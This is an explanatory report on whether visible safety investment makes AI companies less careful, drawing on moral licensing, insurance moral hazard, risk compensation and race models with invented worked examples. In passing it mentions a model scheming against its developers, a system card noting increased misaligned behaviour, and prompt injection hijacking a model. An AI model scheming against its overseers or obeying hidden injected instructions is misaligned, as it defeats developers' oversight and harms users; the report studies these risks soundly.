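# Moral licensing and moral hazard from visible safety investment in AI companies

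## The question and the ideas behind it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models also pay for work that makes those models safer, and people inside and outside the companies can see much of it. The companies employ safety teams, add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. This report calls all of this "visible safety investment".

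Psychologists have long suspected that people may behave less well after a good deed because they feel it gives them permission, an effect called moral licensing. Economists have long had a related concern, called moral hazard, that people may take less care when someone or something else will bear part of the loss. If either idea holds for AI companies, having a large safety team and a published safety framework might lead a developer to launch products faster or review them less strictly.

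Nobody has measured this effect inside an AI developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by an international group of experts, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and drew on economic principles and studies of other fields. Any answer to the question here has to rely on the same kind of indirect evidence.

### The claim and its comparison

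The claim is that a company with visible safety investment takes less care in other decisions than it would without that investment. These are decisions the investment does not settle, such as how long testing lasts, how strictly reviewers treat a product that falls outside the framework, and whether anyone delays a launch over a doubtful result.

If C(1) stands for the care a company takes elsewhere when it has the safety investment, and C(0) for the care the same company would take without it, the claim is that C(1) is smaller than C(0). The main difficulty with nearly all the evidence is that nobody can observe both for one company at one time. A rushed launch at a company with a large safety team shows that the company is imperfect, but it might have rushed more without the team. A comparison with a rival doesn't solve the problem, because the company with the larger team may be building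 more dangerous models or may have hired unusually cautious people from the start, and either could explain a difference in care without licensing.

Safety investment can make a company less careful elsewhere, as claimed, and still make it safer overall. Suppose a new safeguard would cut serious incidents from ten a year to four if nobody changed their behaviour. If staff respond by launching faster and seven incidents happen, the safeguard has prevented three incidents instead of six, so the change in behaviour has offset half of its benefit. Ten incidents would mean a full offset, and twelve would mean that the investment had backfired.

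### How a model reaches release

Developers differ in their procedures and keep revising them, but their models follow a broadly similar path from training to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) outlines how the company first keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), then lets its own staff use them while it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour, and only then releases them to the public.

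Capability tests come next or run at the same time, and their results determine which safeguards a model needs. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws.

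*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the deployment decision under risk evaluation, the stage at which an organisation weighs a risk against criteria it set beforehand. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders reviews launches. Under the procedure OpenAI described in April 2025, the group reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to top management, which can presumably decline it. The details may soon change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework that sets out this procedure in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

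The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looked stricter than the current one. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on Risk Reports and on outside review of them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management, can request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

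The last step is a published report, often called a "system card". The section on the release decision in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes repeated evaluations followed by a choice of safety level. Anthropic reported some increases in misaligned behaviour in specific areas and judged that none was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. That judgement may well have been right, but a change in how carefully a company makes such judgements could go unnoticed.

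A published safety document may have played no part in a company's decision to release a model. Under its framework, Google DeepMind can release a model externally only after it has found the capability assessment acceptable. The company has also published a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) on whether its models can scheme against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether this safety case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was a piece of research.

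People could become less careful at several points along this path. A product team might run fewer tests because it expects the safety team to catch what it misses. Executives, who receive a recommendation rather than a binding decision, might interpret a doubtful result favorably or set a date that leaves testers little time. A board might ask fewer questions of managers who have a long safety framework to show. Outside critics might give a company with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt, removing pressure that would otherwise have slowed it down.

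All but the last of these happen inside the company, where outsiders see little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. It recommends that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

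### Five ways to become less careful

Moral licensing might lead a product manager at an AI company who is proud of its safety team to approve a feature after half the usual tests. The manager need not have done any safety work. Effron and Conway concluded in a 2015 review that watching members of one's own group do good, or merely planning to do good, can be enough to license worse behaviour. A published roadmap of future safety work is one such plan.

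Moral hazard arises when someone else will bear the consequences of a risk, and it does not require pride. For example, a product team might ship a poorly tested tool because the safety team will have to answer for any failure. For moral hazard to support the claim, the safety investment itself has to shift more of the loss onto someone else, as when a good framework leads a regulator to go easier on a company. It isn't enough that many harms from AI fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. Companies may have too little reason to prevent those harms, but that is true whether or not they have a safety team.

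Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. For example, engineers might give an AI agent access to more of the company's systems because a new monitor is watching it. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described how people "use up" the added safety. He thought this likely only when people notice the measure, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to do so. AI developers seem to meet all four conditions, and launch dates give them the reason. Risk compensation differs from risk homeostasis, the stronger theory that people keep returning to a preferred level of perceived risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of social distance during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes the two and reports that compensation was at best partial.

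Free-riding means benefiting from the reputation of a shared programme without doing the work it requires, as when a developer signs an industry safety pledge, advertises that it signed and never runs the tests. The worst offenders may also be the most eager to join, which is called adverse selection. Adverse selection concerns what members were like before they joined, not whether joining changed them.

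Crowding out means safety work loses staff, computing power or time to product work. For example, a company might move processors from its safety researchers to a product launch because it does not have enough for both. This can happen even if nobody feels virtuous and the company bears the loss itself. From outside, it can look just like licensing, because in both cases a company with a well-known safety team takes less care.

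### Credits and credentials

Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, distinguish two versions of licensing. In the first, good deeds earn moral credits, like deposits in a bank account, and a person who has built up credits feels entitled to do something they know is wrong. In the second, good deeds serve as credentials that change how the person interprets the next act, so it no longer seems wrong.

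An executive who cuts a model's testing from six weeks to two might justify it in either way. With credits, the executive thinks that the cut is poor practice, but that the company has done more for safety than anyone and can be excused once. With credentials, the executive thinks that a company this serious about safety would not cut testing recklessly, so two weeks must be enough. Credits run out, and using them should leave the executive feeling somewhat worse, whereas credentials can cover any number of later decisions, provided each is open to a kind reading.

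Merritt and colleagues expected credentials to matter most when both acts belong to the same domain and the second is ambiguous, and credits to matter most when the domains differ. At a company with a safety team, most release decisions are ambiguous and belong to the same domain as the safety work. If licensing occurs in AI companies at all, credentials are therefore the more likely form. They are also the more troublesome form, because the people involved would sincerely deny that they had become less careful. But the role of ambiguity is uncertain. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments and found that ambiguity made no difference.

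Observers can also grant moral licence to other people. In an experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people condemned a corporate executive's suspect conduct less when they knew of his admirable record, unless the conduct was a blatant offence in the same domain as that record, which they saw as hypocrisy. By analogy, critics might excuse a short test period by a safety-minded developer but condemn it harshly for openly breaking its own framework.

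### Two rival explanations

A rival explanation is that competition alone causes the haste. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and developers' policies refer to their rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's revised framework the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one; the earlier limit was "medium risk". Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If competition is the only cause, a company with a safety team hurries just as much as it would without one, and C(1) equals C(0).

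The other rival is moral consistency, in which one good act makes further good acts more likely. C(1) is then larger than C(0) because the safety team's habits spread, and product teams start asking safety questions without being prompted. There is some evidence for such spillovers outside AI. An article by Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh on the website of COSSA (2023) describes delivery drivers who chose their own safety target and then also used their turn signals and seat belts more. It also reports that people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors kept a greater distance from others, though this is weak evidence because cautious people may do both. The article attributes the effect to a sense of personal choice, which would make it less likely to follow from frameworks that companies are required to publish. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit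 California and EU rules.

Doing something good may lead people to keep doing good or make them feel licensed to do less, depending on how they think about the act. Mullen and Monin, in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), found that consistency is more likely when people connect the act with their values, and licensing is more likely when they focus on what they have concretely accomplished. AI companies encourage both ways of thinking, the first through their founding missions and the second through their lists of completed safety goals.

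### What each explanation predicts

Moral licensing requires a good act that people feel is their own or that others can see, and moral hazard requires a loss that falls on someone else, but crowding out can occur without either.

| Explanation | What it needs | What should happen at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing through credits | A good act that people feel as their own or that others see | Care drops after a safety achievement, even in unrelated work; staff know they are cutting a corner; the effect wears off |
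| Licensing through credentials | The same, plus a later decision open to interpretation | Care drops in borderline safety decisions; staff see nothing wrong; the effect can repeat |
| Moral hazard | A loss that falls on someone else | Care drops most where another team, firm or the public would pay for a failure |
| Risk compensation | A belief that the activity has become less dangerous | Care drops in the activity that the safeguard protects, and recovers if people lose faith in the safeguard |
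| Free-riding | A shared programme with weak checks | Members advertise the programme and skip its work; audits reduce the gap |
| Crowding out | Too little staff, computing power or time | Safety work shrinks as product work grows, whoever is watching |
| Competition alone | A rival close behind | Haste follows rivals' launches, with or without a safety team |
| Moral consistency | A good act that people take as a sign of their values | Care rises elsewhere after safety investment |

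Visibility matters most in the licensing rows. Rotella and colleagues found licensing in experiments where other people observed the participants and, after correcting for unpublished results, moderate evidence against it where nobody did. AI companies make their safety work visible. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied 424 articles on OpenAI's website and counted 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" in 2024, against seven of "ethics" and related words. They discuss such language in connection with ethics-washing, where ethics helps a company's reputation but places no real limit on what it does. Ethics-washing describes companies that only talk about safety, whereas the licensing claim also applies to companies whose safety work is real.

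Licensing and crowding out are hard to tell apart in a single launch, but budgets could help. If product reviews become less careful while the safety team is gaining people and computing power, crowding out is a poor explanation, but licensing, moral hazard and risk compensation remain possible. If the safety team is shrinking instead, a shortage of resources may be enough to explain the decline.

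## What insurance shows about taking less care

Economists developed the theory of moral hazard by studying insurance, where it is fairly clear who takes care and who pays for a loss. Kenneth Arrow brought the term from the insurance trade into economics in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He wrote that insurers want the event they cover to be outside the policyholder's control, but that in practice it never entirely is. Most people cannot decide whether their house catches fire, but carelessness makes a fire more likely. Arrow regarded this as a practical limit on insurance and still thought the case for insurance overwhelming.

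Parra and Winter (2023) explain in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that insured people take less care because they bear the whole burden of being careful but get only part of the benefit, since the insurer covers some of the loss. A policy can require fire extinguishers or regular inspections, but it can't specify how closely a driver watches the road.

### Care that the insurer cannot see

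In 1968 Mark Pauly objected that Arrow's argument for full insurance cover treated the size of a medical bill as fixed. *The Contract That Changes the Patient* (Youn, 2026) recounts that patients partly choose how much treatment they get, and may choose more if someone else pays. Using more treatment for this reason is ex post moral hazard, which arises after the loss. Ex ante moral hazard arises before the loss, when insured people do less to prevent it. Only the ex ante kind bears directly on whether AI companies become less careful.

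Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker concluded in 1972 that insurance usually discourages prevention if the insurer cannot observe it (quoted in the blog Healthcare Economist). If the insurer can observe it and lowers the premium in return, policyholders have a reason to be careful again. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses these two situations separately.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, extended the theory beyond insurance. In his model, an "agent" privately chooses how much effort to make, and effort and luck together determine a result. The "principal" sees only the result. A cautious agent would like to pass much of the risk to the principal, but would then have too little reason to make an effort. The best contract therefore leaves the agent with more risk than would be ideal if the principal could see the agent's effort. Holmström's examples included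 employment and the delegation of decisions, so the theory can also apply inside a company.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x)(1 − c)L

Here p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x) is the chance of a loss when the firm spends x on care, L = 100 is the size of the loss, and c is the share that an insurer pays. The firm adds care until one more unit of spending would reduce its own expected loss by one unit, which happens at x = ln(10(1 − c)) if c is no more than 0.9.

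| Insured share c | Care x | Chance of loss | Expected loss, whoever pays | Care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 1% | 1 | 3.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 2% | 2 | 3.61 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |

With half the loss insured, the firm saves 0.69 on care, but the expected loss rises by 1. At 90% cover, it takes no care. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) make the general point that if insurance is complete and nobody can observe care, the insured have no incentive to avoid an accident, so competing insurers typically offer only partial cover.

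Care also depends on how the premium is set. At c = 0.5 the insurer expects to pay out 1 on average, so a fair premium is 1. If the insurer fixes that premium in advance, the firm still chooses x = 1.61 and pays 3.61 in all, more than it would have paid without insurance. Only a firm that dislikes risk would buy such a policy. If the insurer can instead see x and charges p(x)cL, the firm's total cost becomes x + p(x)L, which doesn't depend on the insured share, and care returns to 2.30. So care falls only if the firm passes on part of its loss at a price that doesn't depend on how careful it is.

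The size of the fall depends entirely on the curve chosen for p(x). Whether real people respond this much, or at all, is an empirical question.

### What insured people and firms do

The best-known health insurance experiments mostly didn't measure whether insured people take less care. *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Finkelstein, 2013) draws on two American ones, the RAND health insurance experiment of the 1970s and the Oregon Medicaid experiment of 2008. According to Econlib, Finkelstein found strong evidence of ex post moral hazard, which means that people use more medical services when they pay less for them. Like most health economists, she did not focus on whether insured people smoke more or exercise less. Someone who sees a doctor more often has not become careless. Similarly, a product team at an AI company might send everything to the safety team because reviews are free. This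 might overload the reviewers, but the product team isn't taking less care.

Research on care before a loss is thinner, and its results differ. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects much of it, and cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia as strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. A 2021 study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman looked at American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. This is good evidence that insured drivers could have been more careful, but it doesn't show that buying insurance had made them less careful. Drivers who refuse monitoring might also respond to it differently.

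Some American states have "no-fault" schemes, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash. A large literature comparing these states with the others has found no conclusive evidence that they have higher accident rates. Trout takes this to mean that insurers control moral hazard about equally well under both systems, but it could also mean that most drivers don't think about liability when they drive and take care mainly to avoid being hurt themselves.

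People who buy more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, not fewer. This is probably because worried people do both, so the finding does not rule out moral hazard. Comparing AI companies would be difficult for the same reason if the most cautious ones also hired the largest safety teams. A laboratory experiment by Jantsje Mol, Wouter Botzen and Julia Blasch (2020) avoided some of this difficulty and found weaker moral hazard for very unlikely losses than for more likely ones. Trout suggests that such unlikely losses may never get people's attention. If so, a safety team may not make product staff much less careful about AI catastrophes, because they were taking little care to begin with.

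Studies of firms are closer to the case of AI companies, and pollution insurance is the most useful example. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have sometimes worsened firms' conduct and at best slightly improved it. Trout finds that insurance appears to have reduced harm from rarer, more serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. These studies suggest that moral hazard is a real possibility, but they give no typical size for the effect that could be applied to an AI developer.

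### A product team with a safety team behind it

A safety team in effect insures a product team if it does the checking and takes the blame. Checking and taking the blame have different consequences, which the worked example can show if p(x) now stands for the chance that the product team's work contains a dangerous flaw.

Suppose first that the safety team catches half of all flaws before release, and that the product team takes full blame for the rest. The product team cuts its care from 2.30 to 1.61, which doubles the chance of a flaw to 2%. The safety team still catches half of the flaws, so the offset is full and the public faces the same 1% risk as before.

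If the product team also takes only half the blame for flaws that get through, it cuts its care to 0.92 and the chance of a flaw rises to 4%. The public then faces a 2% risk, twice what it would face with no safety team. With a different curve, the checks could leave the public better off, but shifting the blame would still make things worse. A company can keep the checks without shifting the blame.

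The analogy with insurance is loose in several ways. For example, insurance customers pay for their expected carelessness through their premiums, but a product team gets its protection free, which should make the problem worse.

There is no contract between the two teams either. Parra and Winter use the existence of a contract to distinguish moral hazard from other harms to third parties, though they call even this distinction tenuous. They count employment as moral hazard because no employer can fully specify diligence in a contract, but the employment contract is between the product team and the company. Nobody has promised the product team that the safety team will take any of the blame. After a public failure, executives may well blame both teams, and staff who expect this have good reason to stay careful.

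A safety team can also read test results, question engineers and object to a release, which should reduce moral hazard. A home insurer, by contrast, seldom knows whether anyone left the stove on. How much this helps depends on the team's authority. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management. Arrow described a similar check in medicine, where a doctor who certifies that a treatment is necessary acts as a "controlling agent" for the insurer. The check is imperfect because prescribing more may be convenient for the doctor or please the patient. Safety reviewers who work with the same product managers every week may be similarly tempted to accommodate them.

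Another difference is who gets hurt. Parsons argues in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* that moral hazard has additional dimensions when a policy covers harm to third parties. Trout expects it to be stronger there, because people insured against their own injuries still don't want to be injured. An engineer whose model harms a stranger lacks that reason to be careful, though many engineers presumably care about strangers.

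### Insurers' remedies and their counterparts

Insurers have had a long time to work on the problem, and most of their remedies have some counterpart inside a company.

With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of any loss. Holmström showed that this is the right design if care affects whether an accident happens but not how bad it is. Parra and Winter explain that if care affects only the severity, the insurer should do nearly the opposite, covering small losses in full but large ones only in part. A company could similarly charge the cost of fixing a faulty release to the product team's budget, and hold product managers jointly responsible for the most serious failures. Sharing losses also has drawbacks. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors typically carry almost complete cover, contrary to the theory. She argued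 that doctors want cover because courts make mistakes about negligence, and that making doctors pay part of each claim would weaken the insurer's incentive to defend them. Product managers who fear unfair blame may likewise resist any arrangement that makes them bear part of a loss.

Monitoring gives the insurer some information about care itself. Car insurers can track driving, and nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover. Holmström proved that, in his model, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. The resulting rule is that contracts should use every signal of effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this rule as the result economists believe is the most robust in the field. For an AI company, this is an argument for recording which tests a product team ran before it asked for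 a review, even if the record is a rough guide to how careful the team was.

Under experience rating, the premium depends on past claims. Parra and Winter point out that merely repeating the contract does not help if only the customer's effort is hidden. It helps when the insurer is also unsure how risky the customer is, because a year without accidents then suggests the customer is lower-risk and reduces future premiums. An AI company could similarly require longer testing from teams with a poor record and less from teams with a good one. But if harm takes years to appear, as it did with asbestos, the team responsible may no longer exist. Scrutinizing a team less because of its good record also comes close to treating that record as the kind of moral credential described earlier.

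Exclusions and conditions limit what the insurer covers. Policies commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents, and some cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. A safety team could similarly refuse to review any product that hasn't been through a set list of tests.

All these remedies work best on care that someone can measure. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from simple pay for performance to employees with several tasks. A product team has to be fast as well as careful, and can be careful in many ways. If the company rewards it for passing a list of tests, it may run those tests diligently and neglect everything else. Parra and Winter say that multiple dimensions of care need more research, so insurance theory has no settled answer on whether care in one place reduces care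 in another.

### Insuring AI developers

Some researchers want outside insurers to make AI developers more careful. Trout makes a detailed case for this, and has an interest in it because Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if firms were taking too little care beforehand and the insurer then reduces risk by more than the moral hazard from its cover increases it. Trout thinks AI developers do take too little care to prevent catastrophes that would hurt third parties. They are racing for market share, much safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and one company's accident could ruin every developer's reputation. Founders also tend to be overconfident. Customers and competition already give developers reasons to prevent everyday product faults, so insurers have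 less to add there.

Insurers tend to work hardest at preventing losses when they have a few large clients and a lot of money at stake. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do comparatively well. American Nuclear Insurers, for instance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds. It was already insuring plant operators' liability when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Trout concedes that the accident lends sceptics some support, although nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurer.

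Insurance works badly when avoiding blame is cheaper than avoiding harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that helped clients hire lawyers who hid damaging information, and on employment insurers that coached firms mainly in avoiding lawsuits. An AI insurer might similarly encourage a developer to produce safety documents that would look good in court. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't negligent, because this leaves lawyers less to argue about. Insurers also struggle with fast-changing technology and with harms that take decades to appear.

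Ordinary insurance policies would by default cover few AI catastrophes, so Trout proposes that governments require a handful of leading developers to insure against specific ones, for about $2 billion or more each. Developers could not meet the requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, since these would do little to correct the parent's misjudgements. Trout expects that ordinary insurers would mostly refuse to write policies much above $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk. Trout thinks a broader requirement with coverage limits of around $100 million and many exclusions would achieve little.

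The most serious objection comes from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They argued in 2025, based on the record of cyber insurance, that insurers will find it very hard to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. They expect premiums to depend instead on things that are easy to verify, such as a company's size and the sector that uses its products. In the worked example, such a premium leaves care at 1.61. Trout accepts much of this but replies that such premiums would still make developers pay for deploying their models more widely, and that insurers can refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, such as protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model).

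## Models and arguments about AI developers that gain safety tools

A safety tool, such as a better filter or a training method that makes AI systems more reliable, may lead developers to take more risks in response. This is risk compensation, which differs from the carelessness that insurance encourages by moving a loss onto someone else. Several researchers have modelled risk compensation for AI. Their models can't establish how any real company behaves, but they show what would have to be true for a safety gain to disappear.

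### The safety-performance tradeoff

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a scenario in which safety researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act as people want, and every company learns how to use it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, offers an explanation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager, turned the paper's model into the web app and wrote an account of it.

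In the model, companies compete to build a new technology, and each one chooses how much safety to give up for performance. A curve shows the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided no disaster happens.

A safety breakthrough lets a company build a safer system at any given level of performance. But the company may give up some of that added safety for better performance.

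Competition makes it more tempting to give up safety gains for performance. Suppose two companies are level and both adopt the safety breakthrough. If neither changes its plans, both become safer and they stay level. But either one can get ahead by giving up some of the added safety for better performance, and the other then has to follow or fall behind. They may end up level again, with better products and about as much risk as before. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition can eliminate the safety benefit completely. A company without rivals may also give up added safety for performance, especially if it is unregulated and the harm falls on outsiders.

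How much a company compensates depends on how close it already is to building the most capable system it can. A company that cares little about safety is nearly at this "performance boundary", beyond which further gains would be prohibitively expensive. It can trade little of the extra safety for performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. A safety-conscious company has been holding back and can still increase performance a lot. The model therefore predicts the most compensation from the companies that care most about safety. For them, a small improvement may not increase safety at all, and safety reliably rises only when the improvement is large enough to take them to the boundary.

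Total risk can even rise, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies build more capable systems. That would move the boundary outwards and give even careless companies some room to compensate.

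It is hard to say how far today's developers are from the boundary. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before some models can launch, so if the company follows it, a new safeguard will bring some launches forward. The framework is meant to work this way, and earlier launches need not mean that anyone has become less careful. They become a problem if the remaining risk, added up over more launches and more capable models, exceeds the risk the safeguard removed.

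### The same problem between rival states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) applies similar reasoning to two states racing for a military technology. Each state learns more over time. At any point it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster hurts both states, while losing the race hurts only the loser, a harm the paper calls "enmity".

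In one of their examples, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states can settle on waiting, and on deploying only the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the risk from 22% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further cuts would make it less likely, because the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions and could not respond by taking more risk.

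Total risk seems to rise more easily here than in the model of companies, probably in part because the states choose among only a few versions, so a small change can make them switch. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are already taking the largest risks, like companies at the performance boundary. Most AI companies could survive coming second, so they have more reason to hold back than states that fear for their security, and safety improvements could erode more of that restraint.

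### A worked example with one developer

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It has no rivals in it, so any offset comes from the developer's own choice. A developer picks a launch speed s to maximise

3s − s²/2 − (1 − f)hs

The first two terms are the commercial benefit of speed s, which stops growing at s = 3. Without a safeguard, each unit of speed does harm h. A safeguard blocks a share f of that harm. The developer subtracts all the remaining harm from its own payoff, so there is no moral hazard. Its payoff is highest at s = 3 − (1 − f)h, and the total harm is (1 − f)hs. The table compares no safeguard (f = 0) with one that blocks half the harm (f = 0.5).

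| Case | Speed without, then with the safeguard | Harm without it | Harm with it, if speed stayed the same | Actual harm with it | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 2, then 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 25% |
| h = 2 | 1, then 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| h = 2.5 | 0.5, then 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 2.19 | 250% |
| h = 2, speed capped at 1.5 | 1, then 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |

With h = 1, the product is only mildly dangerous, and the developer was already launching at two thirds of its top speed before it gained the safeguard. It then speeds up a little, which partially offsets the safeguard's benefit and leaves the public with three quarters of it.

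With h = 2, the developer doubles its speed and harm to the public does not change. The safeguard still benefits the developer, whose payoff rises from 0.5 to 2, and customers presumably get better products sooner.

At h = 2.5, the danger had almost kept the product off the market. The safeguard makes a much faster launch worthwhile, so harm rises by 75%, even though the safeguard works as well as in the other cases. If it blocked 90% of the harm, the developer would launch at a speed of 2.75 and total harm would fall to 0.69. At this level of danger, a safeguard has to block more than 80% of the harm to leave the public better off.

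The cap in the last row could be a regulation, a shortage of chips or a fixed testing period. The developer wants to go at 2 but can't, so half of the benefit remains. A company might get a similar result by fixing the length of its tests before it knows how good its safeguards will be.

A developer that ignored harm would launch at speed 3 with or without the safeguard. With h = 2, the safeguard would cut its harm from 6 to 3, a much bigger improvement than the careful developer achieves. But the careful developer does less harm, 2 against 3, so a large offset at a company does not show that the company is worse than its rivals.

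The first of two important assumptions is that the safeguard blocks the same share of harm at any speed. If it worked only up to the developer's present speed, each further unit of speed would be as dangerous as it was without the safeguard, the developer would have no reason to go faster, and harm would halve in every case. By this reasoning, a filter tuned to one model's known faults should cause less compensation than a general technique that also makes the next, more powerful model look safe.

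The example also assumes that the developer knows how well the safeguard works. Suppose that with h = 1 the developer believes the safeguard blocks half the harm, but it blocks only a fifth. The developer launches at 2.5 as before, but harm is back at 2, the same as with no safeguard. Safety work that looks impressive can therefore do damage because people overrate it, even if no one feels licensed by it.

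### When someone else has to meet the standard

A developer can also cut its own safety work because it knows another party will make up the shortfall. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it, say for medical screening. The company invests in safety first, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

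Another example with invented numbers shows how a safety minimum can backfire in the simplest version of their model. Suppose revenue is four times the product's safety level, the company and the specialist split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1, the product's safety level is 2, and each earns 3. If the company added nothing, the specialist would still add only 1, and the company's earnings would fall to 2.

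Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to bring the product up to 1.6. The company can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The company's earnings rise to 3.2, the specialist's fall to 0.64, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues found this effect across a wide range of settings, as long as the company would have invested in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit.

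Minimum safety levels for both firms can prevent this. If the company has to reach 1.1 and the specialist 2.2, the product ends up safer than without regulation, and each firm earns 3.19. Both gain because each can count on the other to meet its minimum. In the full model, the firms also bargain over how to split the revenue, and well-chosen rules can improve performance as well as safety.

This model of safety investment could also apply to a product team that leaves problems for its company's safety team to fix. A minimum standard at the handover as well as at release might prevent that. But the mechanism depends on a binding requirement, and much visible safety investment is voluntary.

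Customers can instead lead an AI provider to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on a provider's AI system. These firms bear costs when the system is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider invests in safety to earn these higher fees, and competition among its customers generally leads it to invest more. The paper assumes that the customers are all alike, and the incentive covers only harms whose costs they bear. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has good reason to care about wrong diagnoses, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

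Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the effect of cheaper computing power rather than safety tools. In their model, developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, and higher performance can make safety harder to achieve. They call a developer safety-conscious if it thinks it must devote a lot of computing power to safety. Cheaper computing power usually makes a disaster less likely if it goes to a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes one more likely if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious. Donors, investors and governments that favour the more careful company would therefore need to know how much more careful it is, which a published safety framework may not show.

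### Races in which nobody gains a safety tool

Most of the 2026 research on AI races is about competition alone. It shows how much companies could rush even if safety investment didn't make them careless, but it doesn't test whether safety investment has that effect.

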